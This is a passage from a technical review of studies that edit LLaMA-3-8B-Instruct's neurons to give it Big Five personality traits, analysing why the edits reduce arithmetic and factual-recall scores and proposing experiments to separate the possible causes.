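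Noise would not produce such a close match, so the small losses in the original study are probably mostly real. The match also makes it unlikely that the large losses come from a fault unrelated to the edits, such as a corrupted model file. Both teams seem to have measured the same effect, though its size differed greatly between them.

### Arithmetic compared with factual recall

Zheng and colleagues also tested the edited models on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The table shows the change in exact match from baselines of 66.4 on TriviaQA and 13.0 on HotpotQA.

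| Trait | TriviaQA, high-trait | TriviaQA, low-trait | HotpotQA, high-trait | HotpotQA, low-trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −5.4 | −5.7 | −4.0 | −0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | −1.8 | −4.3 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| Extraversion | −8.0 | −7.0 | +3.9 | −2.3 |
| Neuroticism | −3.8 | −3.8 | −1.6 | −4.2 |
| Openness | −6.6 | −11.5 | +1.0 | −1.9 |
| Average | −5.1 | −6.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

HotpotQA scores change little in points, but their baseline is so low that relative drops are a better measure. Relative to baseline, the low-trait edits lowered scores by 11% on HotpotQA, 10% on TriviaQA and 54% on GSM8K. The edits therefore impaired combining facts about as much as recalling a single fact, and arithmetic far more.

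Some of the change in HotpotQA scores probably comes from how the answers were worded. The high-extraversion edit raised exact match by 3.9 points but F1, which gives partial credit, by only 0.7. If the model had become better at combining facts, F1 should have clearly risen too. More likely, more of its answers happened to match the wording of the reference answer.

Much of the gap between arithmetic and recall could arise because an arithmetic solution takes several steps, even if each step is no more fragile than recalling a fact. After the low-trait edits, the model kept 90.3% of its TriviaQA score. Suppose a GSM8K solution has five steps, and the edits reduce the chance of getting each step right by the same proportion. The model would then keep 0.903⁵, or about 60%, of its correct solutions. Its accuracy would fall from 75% to 45%, a loss of 30 points, compared with a measured average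 loss of 41.

The same calculation works less well for the high-trait edits, where it predicts a loss of 25 points but the measured average was 16. Recall fell by similar amounts in the two directions, whereas arithmetic fell two and a half times as much in the low-trait direction. This is clearest for extraversion, where making the model more extraverted lowered its trivia score slightly more than making it more introverted did (8.0 points against 7.0), but lowered its arithmetic score only a quarter as much (14.6 against 60.3). The introverted edit must therefore have harmed worked solutions in some way that the trivia scores don't capture.

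An edit can harm factual knowledge more than reasoning. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logical form instead of their content. Performance fell sharply on factual tasks but often held up better on formal logic. The edit suppressed the meaning of the text, which models need for factual questions but largely don't need for formal proofs. Which abilities suffer most therefore depends on what an edit changes as well as on how difficult the test is.

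### Knowledge and instructions in the original study

The original study shows no such gap between arithmetic and knowledge. Deng and colleagues tested everyday knowledge with CommonsenseQA and instruction following with IFEval. The table uses the strict version of IFEval.

| Trait | CommonsenseQA, high-trait | CommonsenseQA, low-trait | IFEval, high-trait | IFEval, low-trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
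| Agreeableness | −0.5 | −2.5 | −3.7 | −4.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.6 | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Extraversion | −0.8 | −1.4 | −5.2 | −2.2 |
| Neuroticism | −7.0 | −0.7 | −4.7 | −2.6 |
| Openness | −0.2 | −1.2 | −2.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | −1.6 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −2.0 |

The ten edits lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points on CommonsenseQA, 1.8 on GSM8K and 2.5 on IFEval. The largest single drop was 7.0 points on CommonsenseQA, a knowledge test, after the high-neuroticism edit. The same edit lowered the score on GSM8K, an arithmetic test, by only 2.4 points. Deng and colleagues noticed that this model's explanations had become anxious and unsure, and they attribute its wrong answers to that.

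The edit for high conscientiousness raised the score on every test. Deng and colleagues found this surprising and reported that the model gave detailed reasons for its answers. But the gains were only 0.3 to 0.6 points, and 0.3 points on GSM8K is about four questions. Gains this small suggest that the edit did no measurable harm, but they are weak evidence that it made the model more capable.

In CommonsenseQA the model chooses from a list of options, while in TriviaQA it has to produce the answer itself. An edited model might still recognise a fact that it could no longer state in the expected words, so the two studies' knowledge scores are not directly comparable.

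### Possible reasons for the disagreement

**Prompt and worked examples.** Deng and colleagues followed the GSM8K settings in Meta's Llama documentation. Zheng and colleagues don't give their prompt or say how many worked examples it contained. Worked examples show a model how to set out a solution, which could keep an edited model on task. Without them, the unedited model might still score almost as well, which would explain why the two baselines are only 2.5 points apart, but an edited model might drift into its new persona.

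The IFEval results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Deng and colleagues ran that test without any examples, and the low-openness edit left the strict score almost unchanged, at 75.9% compared with 75.8%. The same edit lowered the arithmetic score by 66 points in the re-run. At least in the original implementation, the edited model could still follow instructions about the form of a reply without examples.

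**Answer extraction.** A scoring program that finds the final number by looking for a fixed phrase may mark a correct solution wrong because the model ended with a remark in character. Such errors could vary with the persona and so could also produce the same ranking of edits. To explain the drop for low openness, though, the program would have to reject correct solutions to about seven of every eight problems the model used to solve. Reading fifty of the failed answers would show whether this had happened, but Zheng and colleagues don't describe any of the edited model's arithmetic.

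When Deng and colleagues recorded neurons on the personality questions, they used a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes the model less likely to reuse a token. Arithmetic solutions need to repeat numbers, so the same penalty in the GSM8K re-run could have harmed an edited model whose predictions of the next number were already less certain. Neither paper reports that the re-run used this penalty, and the unedited model's good score suggests that any such penalty had little effect on its own.

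NPTI changes a neuron at its gate, whereas DPN-LE changes the activation after the gate has been multiplied by the input's dot product, u · x. If Zheng and colleagues applied NPTI's increase at that later point, their edit would differ from NPTI's despite using the same γ, because it would add a fixed multiple of each neuron's output vector at every token, even when u · x is near zero.

The re-run may also have edited a different number of neurons. Deng and colleagues report around 20,000 trait neurons but don't make clear whether this covers both ends of a trait. If it does, the re-run edited roughly twice as many, since it seems to have changed about 43,000.

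A modest difference in effective strength could matter a lot, because activation edits can fail abruptly. In the tests of DPN-LE, raising γ from 1.0 to 1.5 cut the average fluency score from 9.33 to 5.42 out of 10. Similarly, making NPTI slightly stronger might turn a loss of a few points into a much larger one.

### The missing check on personality and fluency

Zheng and colleagues could have narrowed the possibilities by measuring personality and fluency in their re-run, but they copied NPTI's scores for both from the original paper into their comparison table. We therefore don't know whether the model that lost 66 points on arithmetic also reached the published scores of 8.50 for openness and 9.83 for fluency.

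If the re-run's answers to personality questions were barely readable, its edit was probably stronger than the original's. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found similar failures in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model after steering its learned features instead of its neurons. Steering the model to be "educational" made its answers incoherent and cut its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Losses as large as those in the re-run are therefore possible even when the intended trait sounds helpful.

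The TriviaQA results suggest that the re-run did not break the model to this extent. Even with the low-openness edit, exact match was 54.9, or 83% of the baseline, which a model that produced only nonsense could not have reached. The edited model may still have lost coherence over longer solutions, which trivia answers are too short to reveal.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) are a third team to have run NPTI since the original paper. In *Personality Vector*, they compared it with their own method, which adds the weight changes from personality fine-tuning to a model. They tested the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with γ between 0.1 and 2.0. The models answered questionnaire items in an interview format, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

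On Llama, NPTI moved agreeableness only between 3.0 and 4.2. The unedited model scored 4.24, so even at a γ of 2.0 the high-trait edit did not raise agreeableness. The original study reported near-maximal agreeableness at a γ of 1.4. Different questions and a different model may explain the gap, especially since the unedited model was already agreeable. Still, NPTI was much more harmful in one re-run than in the original paper, and much weaker in the other. Sun and colleagues did not test the NPTI models' general capability, so we can't tell from their work which arithmetic results are right.

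Both original teams had a reason to prefer their own results, since one was presenting NPTI and the other a rival to it. Both link to their code, so the most direct test would be to run both versions on the same GSM8K questions with the same prompt, then score personality and fluency with the same settings. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the ranking of the edits much better than the size of any loss.

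### Why low-trait edits cost more

Zheng and colleagues believe that low-trait edits do more harm because the model has to suppress its usual way of writing, whereas high-trait edits only amplify what is already there. They reason that language models "typically operate in a positive state", but they did not test this explanation.

Neuroticism shows that "low-trait" isn't quite the right description. In both studies, it was the only trait for which the high-trait edit cost more arithmetic. A chat model is normally calm, so the neurotic edit is the one that moves it away from its usual manner. If we group the edits by whether they make the model a more or less pleasant assistant, the pattern holds for all five traits in both studies:

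| Edit | Deng and colleagues, average GSM8K loss | Zheng and colleagues, average GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|
| Towards open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or calm | 0.7 | 13.5 |
| Towards closed, unconscientious, introverted, disagreeable or neurotic | 3.0 | 43.3 |

This fits the idea of a positive default, but the proposed reason for the extra damage is harder to accept. NPTI silences one group of neurons and raises the other's activity whether it pushes the trait up or down. A low-trait edit could still remove more of the model's normal activity if the neurons it silences are usually more active than those a high-trait edit silences. Comparing the two groups' activations on arithmetic problems would show whether they are.

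Extraversion is also a problem for the explanation. Sun and colleagues gave the unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct an extraversion score of 2.80 out of 5, which is slightly introverted. An introverted edit should then require no more suppression than an extraverted one, yet it reduced arithmetic performance about four times as much in the re-run. This is only a rough check because the newer model may differ from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

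The number of neurons doesn't explain the difference between directions either. For agreeableness, Zheng and colleagues count 21,008 high-trait neurons and 21,083 low-trait neurons, but the low-trait edit lowered the arithmetic score by more than twice as much. With DPN-LE, their own method, edits towards the pleasant end of a trait lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 7.9 points, and edits towards the unpleasant end lowered them by 7.5. If moving a model away from its default were harmful in itself, the unpleasant edits should have lowered scores more here too. The asymmetry may come from how NPTI selects and changes neurons.

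A simple way to test whether suppression causes the extra loss would be to run the two halves of NPTI separately. One run would only silence the opposing neurons, and the other would only raise the activation of the target neurons. If suppression is the cause, most of the extra loss should appear in the first run.

### The claim that neurons are "multifunctional"

Zheng and colleagues infer that neurons serve both personality and general knowledge from the capability losses and their plots of persona prompts, but neither kind of evidence identifies a neuron that does both.

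The plots come from principal component analysis (PCA). In each layer of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a prompt produces a list of 14,336 neuron activations. PCA finds the weighted combination of neurons along which the prompts differ most, then a second combination that captures the most remaining variation. Each prompt becomes a point whose coordinates are its values on such combinations. The clusters for opposite personas are further apart in deeper layers.

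The clusters show that the model's activations differ between the two kinds of prompt. Some of this difference may come from vocabulary, since a high-openness description has words such as "creative" and "curious" where a low-openness one has "practical" and "conventional".

Plots of a model's activations on persona prompts cannot reveal which neurons also carry knowledge. Two models could have identical activations on every persona prompt, and therefore identical plots, even if the neurons that separate the personas are essential for arithmetic in one model and inactive during arithmetic in the other.

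PCA could still be useful as a first step. It gives every neuron a weight in each combination, so researchers could list the neurons that contribute most to separating the personas, then record their activity during arithmetic and factual questions. They could test the claim directly by plotting each neuron's response to personality against its effect on factual answers.

Sun and colleagues ran personality-changed models on arithmetic problems, but they changed personality by fine-tuning rather than by editing neurons. They compared each fine-tuned model's internal vectors with the original model's. On personality questions, the vectors became less similar in deeper layers. On GSM8K problems, they found no significant differences, and they suggest that the personality change leaves general reasoning undisturbed. However, they did not report GSM8K accuracy for these models, and a change too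 small to show up in the similarity of whole vectors could still change a digit in an answer. The result suggests that changing personality need not affect arithmetic, but it doesn't show which neurons personality and arithmetic share.

The capability losses are more relevant to the claim than the plots, but they are also ambiguous. They show that changing the trait neurons can disturb arithmetic, but not that the model normally uses those neurons for arithmetic, because raising a neuron that is usually quiet during a calculation could also disturb it. In the earlier two-neuron example, raising the anxious-tone neuron damaged the arithmetic fact far more than silencing it did. NPTI raises and silences neurons at the same time, so we can't tell from its total effect whether it disrupted a calculation or removed something the calculation depends on.

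The recall scores limit how far the claim applies to stored facts. If a fact depends on about 13 scattered neurons, an average NPTI edit would change at least one of them for roughly 72% of facts by chance alone. In the re-run, TriviaQA exact match fell by only 8% to 10% of its baseline on average. If the 72% estimate is roughly right, changing a neuron that a fact shares with a trait is usually not enough to make the model forget the fact.

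## Do shared neurons cause the damage, or does the new personality?

A personality edit could lower a model's scores even if no neuron served both personality and knowledge. A model that writes like an anxious person may abandon correct answers, and a very large edit may disrupt the model whichever neurons it changes. Studies that change personality by prompting or training, without selecting neurons, show that a persona can reduce accuracy on its own. However, the persona probably can't explain the largest arithmetic losses under NPTI, and no experiment has measured how much shared neurons contribute to the other losses.

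### Four explanations

According to Zheng and colleagues, the edited neurons are used for general knowledge as well as personality, so changing them disturbs both. If they are right, undoing the edit on only the neurons used in knowledge tasks should restore most of the lost accuracy.

The new persona may also make the model's answers worse. Deng and colleagues suggested this for their high-neuroticism edit, after noticing that the model explained its answers in an anxious, unsure way. If so, the model still has the knowledge but uses it badly, and a prompt that produced the same persona equally strongly should harm its answers just as much.

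The damage may instead come from the size of the edit. Later layers were trained on activations in a certain range and in certain combinations, so values far outside that range could disrupt everything the model does. If so, an equally large edit to random neurons should do about as much damage.

Finally, the edit may add the trait where the model would normally leave it out. A model with an outgoing persona prompt can drop the persona while it works out 7 × 8, but NPTI edits the model at every token, including the digits. Even if each edited neuron responded only to the trait, the edit could make a chatty word more likely where the answer should be a number. Suppose the right digit has a probability of 90% and a chatty word has 2%. If the edit makes the chatty word 20 times as likely relative to every other token, the digit's probability falls to 65%. Such an edit should reduce accuracy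 more than an equally strong prompt, and more than a random edit, which carries no trait signal.

| Explanation | Prompt with the same trait score | Random edit of the same size | Undoing the edit on neurons that knowledge tasks use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | little loss | smaller loss | accuracy returns |
| Worse persona | same loss | little loss | little change while the persona lasts |
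| Values out of range | little loss | similar loss | partial return, because the edit is now smaller |
| Trait signal at every token | little loss | little loss | little change while the signal lasts |

Several of these effects could occur in the same edited model, so an experiment has to measure how much each one contributes.

### When it matters that a neuron is shared

Sharing neurons has different consequences for the two halves of an NPTI edit. One half silences the neurons of the opposite trait by setting their positive gate values to zero. This changes nothing for a neuron whose gate value is already zero or below during a calculation, so this half can do harm only through neurons that are active in the calculation, as the shared-neuron explanation requires.

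Raising a neuron by a fixed amount is different. DPN-LE adds γsᵢ to the activation of each selected neuron, where sᵢ is the difference between the neuron's average activations for the high-trait and low-trait prompts. The layer's output then changes by

γ(s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₙvₙ),

where the v's are the neurons' output vectors. The neurons' original activations don't appear in this sum. A neuron that is silent in every arithmetic problem therefore does exactly as much harm as one that is active in all of them, if the two have the same output vector and the same s. The harm depends on whether later layers use that output direction when they calculate.

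Recording which trait neurons are active during arithmetic, as a test of sharing, would therefore be informative about silencing but could mislead about raising.

### Training a model to be warm

The most careful test of a persona's side effects comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

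The warm models made more mistakes on all four main tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for the model and the test, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate an average increase of 7.4 points. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the estimate to 7.0.

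Fine-tuning of any kind might have caused these errors, so they also trained Qwen2.5-32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss. The paper acknowledges that the cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth. They also didn't train a cold version of the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the model most like the one that NPTI edits.

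Asking the same three models to be warm in a system prompt also reduced accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. A prompt doesn't change the weights or target particular neurons, so this is the clearest evidence that a persona alone can cause errors. The largest losses, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B, came when the user's question included a wrong belief.

The warm models probably kept much of their knowledge. The accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 points on plain questions to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. If the warm models had lost the facts, the user's mood should not have affected the gap. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed except in the eight-billion-parameter Llama, which lost 8.6 points. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warmth training changes how a model weighs accuracy against other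 aims in conversation.

Warmth resembles high agreeableness, so these results can be compared with the edit for that trait. In the NPTI re-run by Zheng and colleagues, the high-agreeableness edit lowered TriviaQA scores by 5.4 points, close to the 4.9-point drop from warmth training. The comparison is approximate because the NPTI figure counts exact matches, while GPT-4o graded the warm models' answers. The same edit also lowered GSM8K accuracy by 15.1 points, whereas all five warm models kept roughly their original GSM8K scores. A friendlier persona could therefore explain the edit's drop on TriviaQA, but it explains the GSM8K drop poorly.

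### Big Five personas and arithmetic

Warmth is only one kind of personality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, tested both ends of all five traits on LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, a larger version of the model that NPTI edits. They induced each persona in three ways:

- a prompt such as "You are a person with low openness"
- fine-tuning on short dialogues in which one speaker has the intended personality
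- preference training on the same dialogues, which teaches the model to favour the in-character reply over the reply of the opposite character

The dialogues came from a generator trained on about 850,000 Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores. During testing, the trained models also received a short instruction that named the trait.

The table shows the change in mathematics score from 59.8, the score of the model without a persona. Each score is the average of the results on GSM8K and MathQA, a second set of word problems.

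| Persona | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | −5.2 | +4.8 | +1.1 |
| Low openness | −8.0 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| High conscientiousness | −6.6 | +4.9 | +1.8 |
| Low conscientiousness | −27.7 | +2.7 | −5.4 |
| High extraversion | −3.2 | +4.4 | −0.1 |
| Low extraversion | −26.4 | +4.9 | +2.9 |
| High agreeableness | +0.6 | +5.2 | −0.5 |
| Low agreeableness | −4.7 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
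| High neuroticism | −30.7 | −0.4 | −37.7 |
| Low neuroticism | +2.0 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| Average | −11.0 | +3.1 | −3.2 |

A one-sentence prompt can therefore halve a large model's mathematics score without changing its weights or editing its neurons. Personas at the pleasant end of a trait (open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable or calm) lost 2.5 points on average, and those at the unpleasant end lost 19.5. The unpleasant end was worse for every trait. NPTI showed the same asymmetry in both studies, so at least some of it may come from the personas and not from how NPTI selects neurons.

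The size of the loss depends heavily on how the model acquired the persona. For high neuroticism, all three methods produced the maximum score of 5.0 on the BFI questionnaire, but the mathematics scores were 29.1 with the prompt, 59.4 after fine-tuning and 22.1 after preference training. Because questionnaires are a poor guide to behaviour, Li and colleagues also used a classifier to rate the personality in newly written dialogue. The prompted and fine-tuned models did about equally well, while the preference-trained models expressed the traits more strongly. A model can therefore sound neurotic in conversation and still solve mathematics problems.

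One possible reason is that the fine-tuned models showed the persona in dialogue but not in mathematics. The training examples were all social exchanges, and the paper doesn't report how anxious the mathematical solutions sounded. If the persona did disappear, these models are poor evidence of how well a model calculates in character. They would still fit the idea that a persona does little harm when the model can drop it, which it can't do when the edit is applied at every token.

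Some of the changes may reflect the form of the answers more than the reasoning. Without a persona, the 70-billion-parameter model scored only 53.7 on commonsense questions, and fine-tuning raised this to about 79. The model is unlikely to have learned that much common sense from made-up chat, but fine-tuning may have taught it to answer in a form that the scoring program could read. A persona prompt could make answers harder for the program to read, which would exaggerate the mathematical losses in the first column. The same problem may explain why the high-conscientiousness prompt lowered the combined score on MMLU and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 54.0 to 36.2, since it's hard to see why a diligent persona would make a model so much less knowledgeable.

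### Which edits the persona could explain

The best evidence for the persona explanation comes from high neuroticism, which went with poor commonsense results under both editing and prompting. Among Deng and colleagues' neuron edits, the neurotic one was by far the most harmful on CommonsenseQA. Li and colleagues changed only the prompt, and high neuroticism still gave the lowest commonsense score of their ten prompted personas, at 49.5.

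Even here, it isn't clear that the anxiety caused the mistakes. The edit might have separately weakened the model's reasoning and made its tone anxious. Deng and colleagues read the replies but don't report how often the model hedged, or whether its anxious answers were wrong more often than its calm ones.

The weighted version of DPN-LE, which makes larger changes to neurons with larger effect sizes, lowered GSM8K scores by 17.9 points for low extraversion and 11.4 for high neuroticism, the two largest drops from any edit. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these traits share more neurons with reasoning. But low extraversion and high neuroticism were also among the three personas that reduced performance most when Li and colleagues used only prompts. The persona explanation fits Zheng and colleagues' two results at least as well, and doesn't require any shared neurons.

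The new personality is a much worse explanation for the damage on low openness. The model lost 66.0 points with that edit in the NPTI re-run, but only 8.0 with the corresponding prompt. The prompt did change the model's questionnaire answers, lowering its BFI openness from 4.4 to 1.8. Low agreeableness is similar, with losses of 33.2 points from the edit and 4.7 from the prompt. Across all ten personas, the prompted losses correlate only weakly with those in the NPTI re-run (0.42), and with ten values a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

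These comparisons involve models of very different sizes, and playing a character might hurt the eight-billion-parameter model's arithmetic more. The NPTI and DPN-LE papers both compare their methods with persona prompts on trait strength, but neither reports how those prompts affected GSM8K scores, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

### Pushing activations out of range

If an edit causes damage by pushing activations out of their normal range, the damage should be small at first and then rise sharply as the edit gets stronger. The DPN-LE tests show this pattern for fluency. The table gives the average scores for all five traits and the scores for extraversion, which broke down most severely. The unedited model should score about 6 for the trait, and the lowest possible fluency score is 2.

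| Edit strength γ | Average trait score | Average fluency | Extraversion trait score | Extraversion fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.32 | 9.98 | 7.33 | 9.99 |
| 0.8 | 8.02 | 9.85 | 7.99 | 9.89 |
| 1.0 | 8.59 | 9.33 | 8.39 | 9.20 |
| 1.2 | 8.85 | 8.17 | 8.07 | 7.61 |
| 1.5 | 8.49 | 5.42 | 6.20 | 2.67 |

As γ rose from 1.0 to 1.5, fluency under the extraversion edit fell almost to the minimum, while the trait score returned nearly to its starting level. A stronger persona can't have caused this loss of fluency, because the persona was getting weaker. The edit had become strong enough to destroy the text, including whatever made it sound extraverted or introverted.

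Zheng and colleagues measured general capability only at γ = 0.8, where fluency was still 9.85 but GSM8K accuracy had fallen by 7.7 points on average. Arithmetic therefore got worse before the writing visibly collapsed, though fluency may just be a less sensitive measure. Deng and colleagues didn't vary the edit strength in their arithmetic tests either, so neither paper shows whether accuracy declines steadily or suddenly.

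We can estimate how unusual the activations are at γ = 0.8. The difference s between a neuron's two averages is its effect size d times its standard deviation, so DPN-LE shifts the neuron's activation by γ × d standard deviations. For a neuron whose effect size is just above the threshold of 0.8, the shift is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 standard deviations, which leaves most individual activations well within their normal range.

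Together, the shifts are much more unusual. DPN-LE edits about 72 neurons per layer and moves all of them towards the same personality. If the neurons varied independently, then:

1. Moving each by 0.64 standard deviations would change their sum by 72 × 0.64, or about 46.
2. The sum of 72 independent values has a standard deviation of √72, or about 8.5.
3. The edit would therefore move the sum by 46 / 8.5, or about 5.4 standard deviations.

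The activations of trait neurons presumably tend to rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower for neurons near the threshold. It would be higher for neurons with larger effect sizes. NPTI can push individual neurons much further out of their usual range.

Adding a large vector to the residual stream can harm arithmetic even if the vector's direction has nothing to do with arithmetic. Before each layer's neurons process the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard length. Suppose the residual stream has length 1 and an edit adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.75. The combined length is 1.25, so rescaling leaves the original content at 80% of its former strength. A random vector of the same length would have the same effect.

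### The missing random-neuron control

A control that edits random neurons would show how much of the damage comes from the size of the edit alone. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues report such a control. No other personality study seems to have measured general capability after a random edit of equal size and strength, though one may exist.

In the study of safety neurons, copying activations into random neurons had no effect. This is encouraging, but the copied values came from a closely related model processing the same text, so they were more likely to be within the normal range than values raised by a fixed amount.

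A fair control takes more than an equal number of random neurons. The output vectors of trait neurons probably reinforce one another, while those of random neurons mostly cancel. The sum of 72 vectors of length 1 has length 72 if they all point the same way, but typically only about 8.5 if their directions are random. A random edit could therefore seem harmless just because it adds a much shorter vector to the residual stream.

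Researchers would need two versions of the control. In the first, they change each random neuron by as much as the trait edit changes a trait neuron. In the second, they scale up the random changes until the total vector added to the residual stream is as long as the one from the trait edit. If only the second version reduces accuracy, the length of the added vector matters more than the number of neurons.

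### How much each explanation can account for

In the original NPTI study, GSM8K accuracy fell by only 1.8 points on average, and a change of persona could easily account for the whole drop.

The re-run's average loss of 28.4 points is harder to explain. If Li and colleagues' prompted personas are a fair guide, the persona accounts for 11.0 points, or 39%. But their score averages two tests, so if the tests had equal weight and the entire loss was on GSM8K, the figure would double to 22 points, or 77%. Their fine-tuned models suggest that a persona need not lower scores at all. The persona could therefore account for anywhere from none to about three quarters of the average loss. For low openness, which had the largest loss, even the doubled figure accounts for only 16 of the 66 points, so at least three quarters of that loss probably has another cause.

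For factual recall, the new personality may be the main cause. The re-run lowered TriviaQA scores by 5.8 points on average, not much more than warmth training did. This comparison covers only one kind of personality, and warmth may cause errors for reasons that don't apply to a disagreeable or careless personality.

No one has measured how much of the damage comes from out-of-range activations. If the re-run's edit was effectively stronger than the original's, these activations may account for much of the gap between the two NPTI studies.

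The evidence that a signal at every token causes harm is indirect. Fine-tuned models can express a personality in conversation without losing their ability to do arithmetic. This result and Sun, Baek and Kim's comparison of internal vectors both suggest that some of the harm comes from imposing the trait during calculation, but neither measures how much.

Shared neurons could explain most of the damage that the new personality doesn't, or almost none of it. No study has restored the shared neurons in an edited model and checked whether its accuracy recovered. The multifunctional neurons that Zheng and colleagues describe are a reasonable hypothesis, but no one has measured how much of the damage they cause, if any.

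### An experiment to separate the explanations

LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct is the obvious model for the experiment, and low openness and high neuroticism are the traits to test first, because the persona seems to explain little of the loss for one trait and much of it for the other.

1. **Match the personas.** Adjust a prompt and a neuron edit until a judge model gives their answers to open questions the same trait score. Also have the judge rate the tone of their arithmetic solutions, since the prompted model may drop its persona there.
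2. **Add the controls.** Edit random neurons from the same layers with similar typical activations, in both the versions described above. These edits should have little effect on the trait, so researchers would match them to the neuron edit by size instead of by trait score.
3. **Scramble the trait signal.** Edit the original trait neurons by the same amounts, but choose at random whether each one goes up or down. This disturbs the same neurons without pushing them all towards one personality.
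4. **Measure accuracy and hedging separately.** Record whether the final answer is right, how often the model expresses doubt, and how often it reaches the right number and then abandons it.
5. **Test the calculation itself.** Give each model the first few lines of a correct solution in neutral language and record the probability of the next number.
6. **Restore the shared neurons.** Find the neurons whose removal harms arithmetic or recall in the unedited model. In the edited model, replace their activations with those of the unedited model on the same text.

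If the new personality causes the damage, prompting the model to adopt it should reduce accuracy as much as the edit does, and errors should be more common in answers that hedge. The edited model should also still give the correct next number a high probability when it is given the earlier steps. If it gets the next number wrong even after a calm and correct beginning, the edit has damaged its ability to calculate.

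The scrambled edit, which raises or lowers the shared neurons at random, helps to show whether the damage comes from disturbing those neurons or from the personality they jointly express. If accuracy falls as much as it did under the original edit, the disturbance matters more. If accuracy recovers, the combined personality signal probably caused the damage. Random changes also add up to a shorter total vector, so the edit needs a second version scaled to the original length.

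Restoring neurons also needs a control, because restoring any edited neurons makes the edit smaller. Researchers should restore an equal number of other edited neurons, matched for how much the edit had changed them, and compare how much accuracy each restoration recovers. They should also strengthen the remaining edit until the trait score returns to its level before the restoration. Otherwise accuracy might return only because the persona had faded. If restoring the shared neurons still recovers much more accuracy than the control, sharing is a cause of the loss, and the difference between the two recoveries shows roughly how much of the loss it causes.

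The test edit should lower the GSM8K score by at least 10 points or so. On the benchmark's 1,319 questions, two independent scores near 75% can differ by about 3 points by chance, so the small losses in the original NPTI study would be too hard to divide among four causes. The prompted personas are the easiest place to start because both teams already had suitable prompts. Running them on GSM8K would narrow the range for how much of the loss comes from the personality.

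## Does editing fewer neurons, or parts of their range, spare knowledge?

DPN-LE edits about 1,400 neurons, while NPTI edits about 43,000. In the DPN-LE team's tests, DPN-LE lowered arithmetic scores much less than NPTI, but its edits were also weaker and reduced factual recall about as much. NeuronLens edits a neuron only while its activation lies in a certain range, which does little damage to ordinary text but separates similar concepts poorly. Neither DPN-LE nor NeuronLens checks whether a neuron matters for knowledge before editing it. A method for updating facts comes closer to making this check, and parts of it could be adapted for editing traits.

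### How DPN-LE chooses and changes neurons

Zheng and colleagues designed DPN-LE to change only neurons that respond strongly to one end of a trait.

1. Pair 1,000 questions with a high-trait and a low-trait persona description, and record every neuron's activation h at the last token of each prompt.
2. For each neuron i, calculate sᵢ, its mean activation for the high-trait prompts minus its mean for the low-trait prompts. The values for one layer make up that layer's steering vector.
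3. Divide sᵢ by the neuron's pooled standard deviation to get its effect size dᵢ. Keep neurons with dᵢ above 0.8 or below −0.8.
4. Of these, keep only the neurons whose sᵢ is among the largest 0.5% in the layer, ignoring its sign.
5. While the model writes, change each selected neuron and leave the rest alone:

high-trait edit: hᵢ becomes hᵢ + γsᵢ

low-trait edit: hᵢ becomes hᵢ − γsᵢ

Suppose a neuron averages 0.6 for extraverted prompts and 0.2 for introverted ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference s is then 0.4, and the effect size d is 1.0. If 0.4 is among the layer's largest differences, an extraverted edit with γ at 0.8 adds 0.32 to the neuron's activation. A second neuron that averages 0.02 and 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has a larger effect size of 2.0, but DPN-LE leaves it out because its s is only 0.01.

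Zheng and colleagues edit layers 12 to 31 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. On average they select 711 high-trait and 713 low-trait neurons per trait, or 1,424 in all. Like NPTI, they change both groups in every edit, so the right comparison is with all 43,363 of NPTI's neurons, about 30 times as many.

The effect-size filter removes very few neurons. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, the largest 0.5% are about 72 neurons, or about 1,434 across the 20 edited layers. With both filters, 1,424 remain. Even in the two cases where Zheng and colleagues found the most neurons with a large s but a small effect size, the filter removed only 1% to 4%. DPN-LE therefore selects neurons almost entirely by the raw difference. A neuron with large activations in all kinds of text can reach a large raw difference more easily than one with small activations, so this method may disproportionately select neurons that the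 model uses widely.

A neuron can't be in both the high-trait and low-trait groups, because its effect size can't be both above 0.8 and below −0.8. Zheng and colleagues call the selected neurons "trait-exclusive", but this means only that each neuron is linked more strongly to one end of the trait than to the other. The same neuron may still be used in arithmetic or recall.

### What DPN-LE cost in arithmetic and recall

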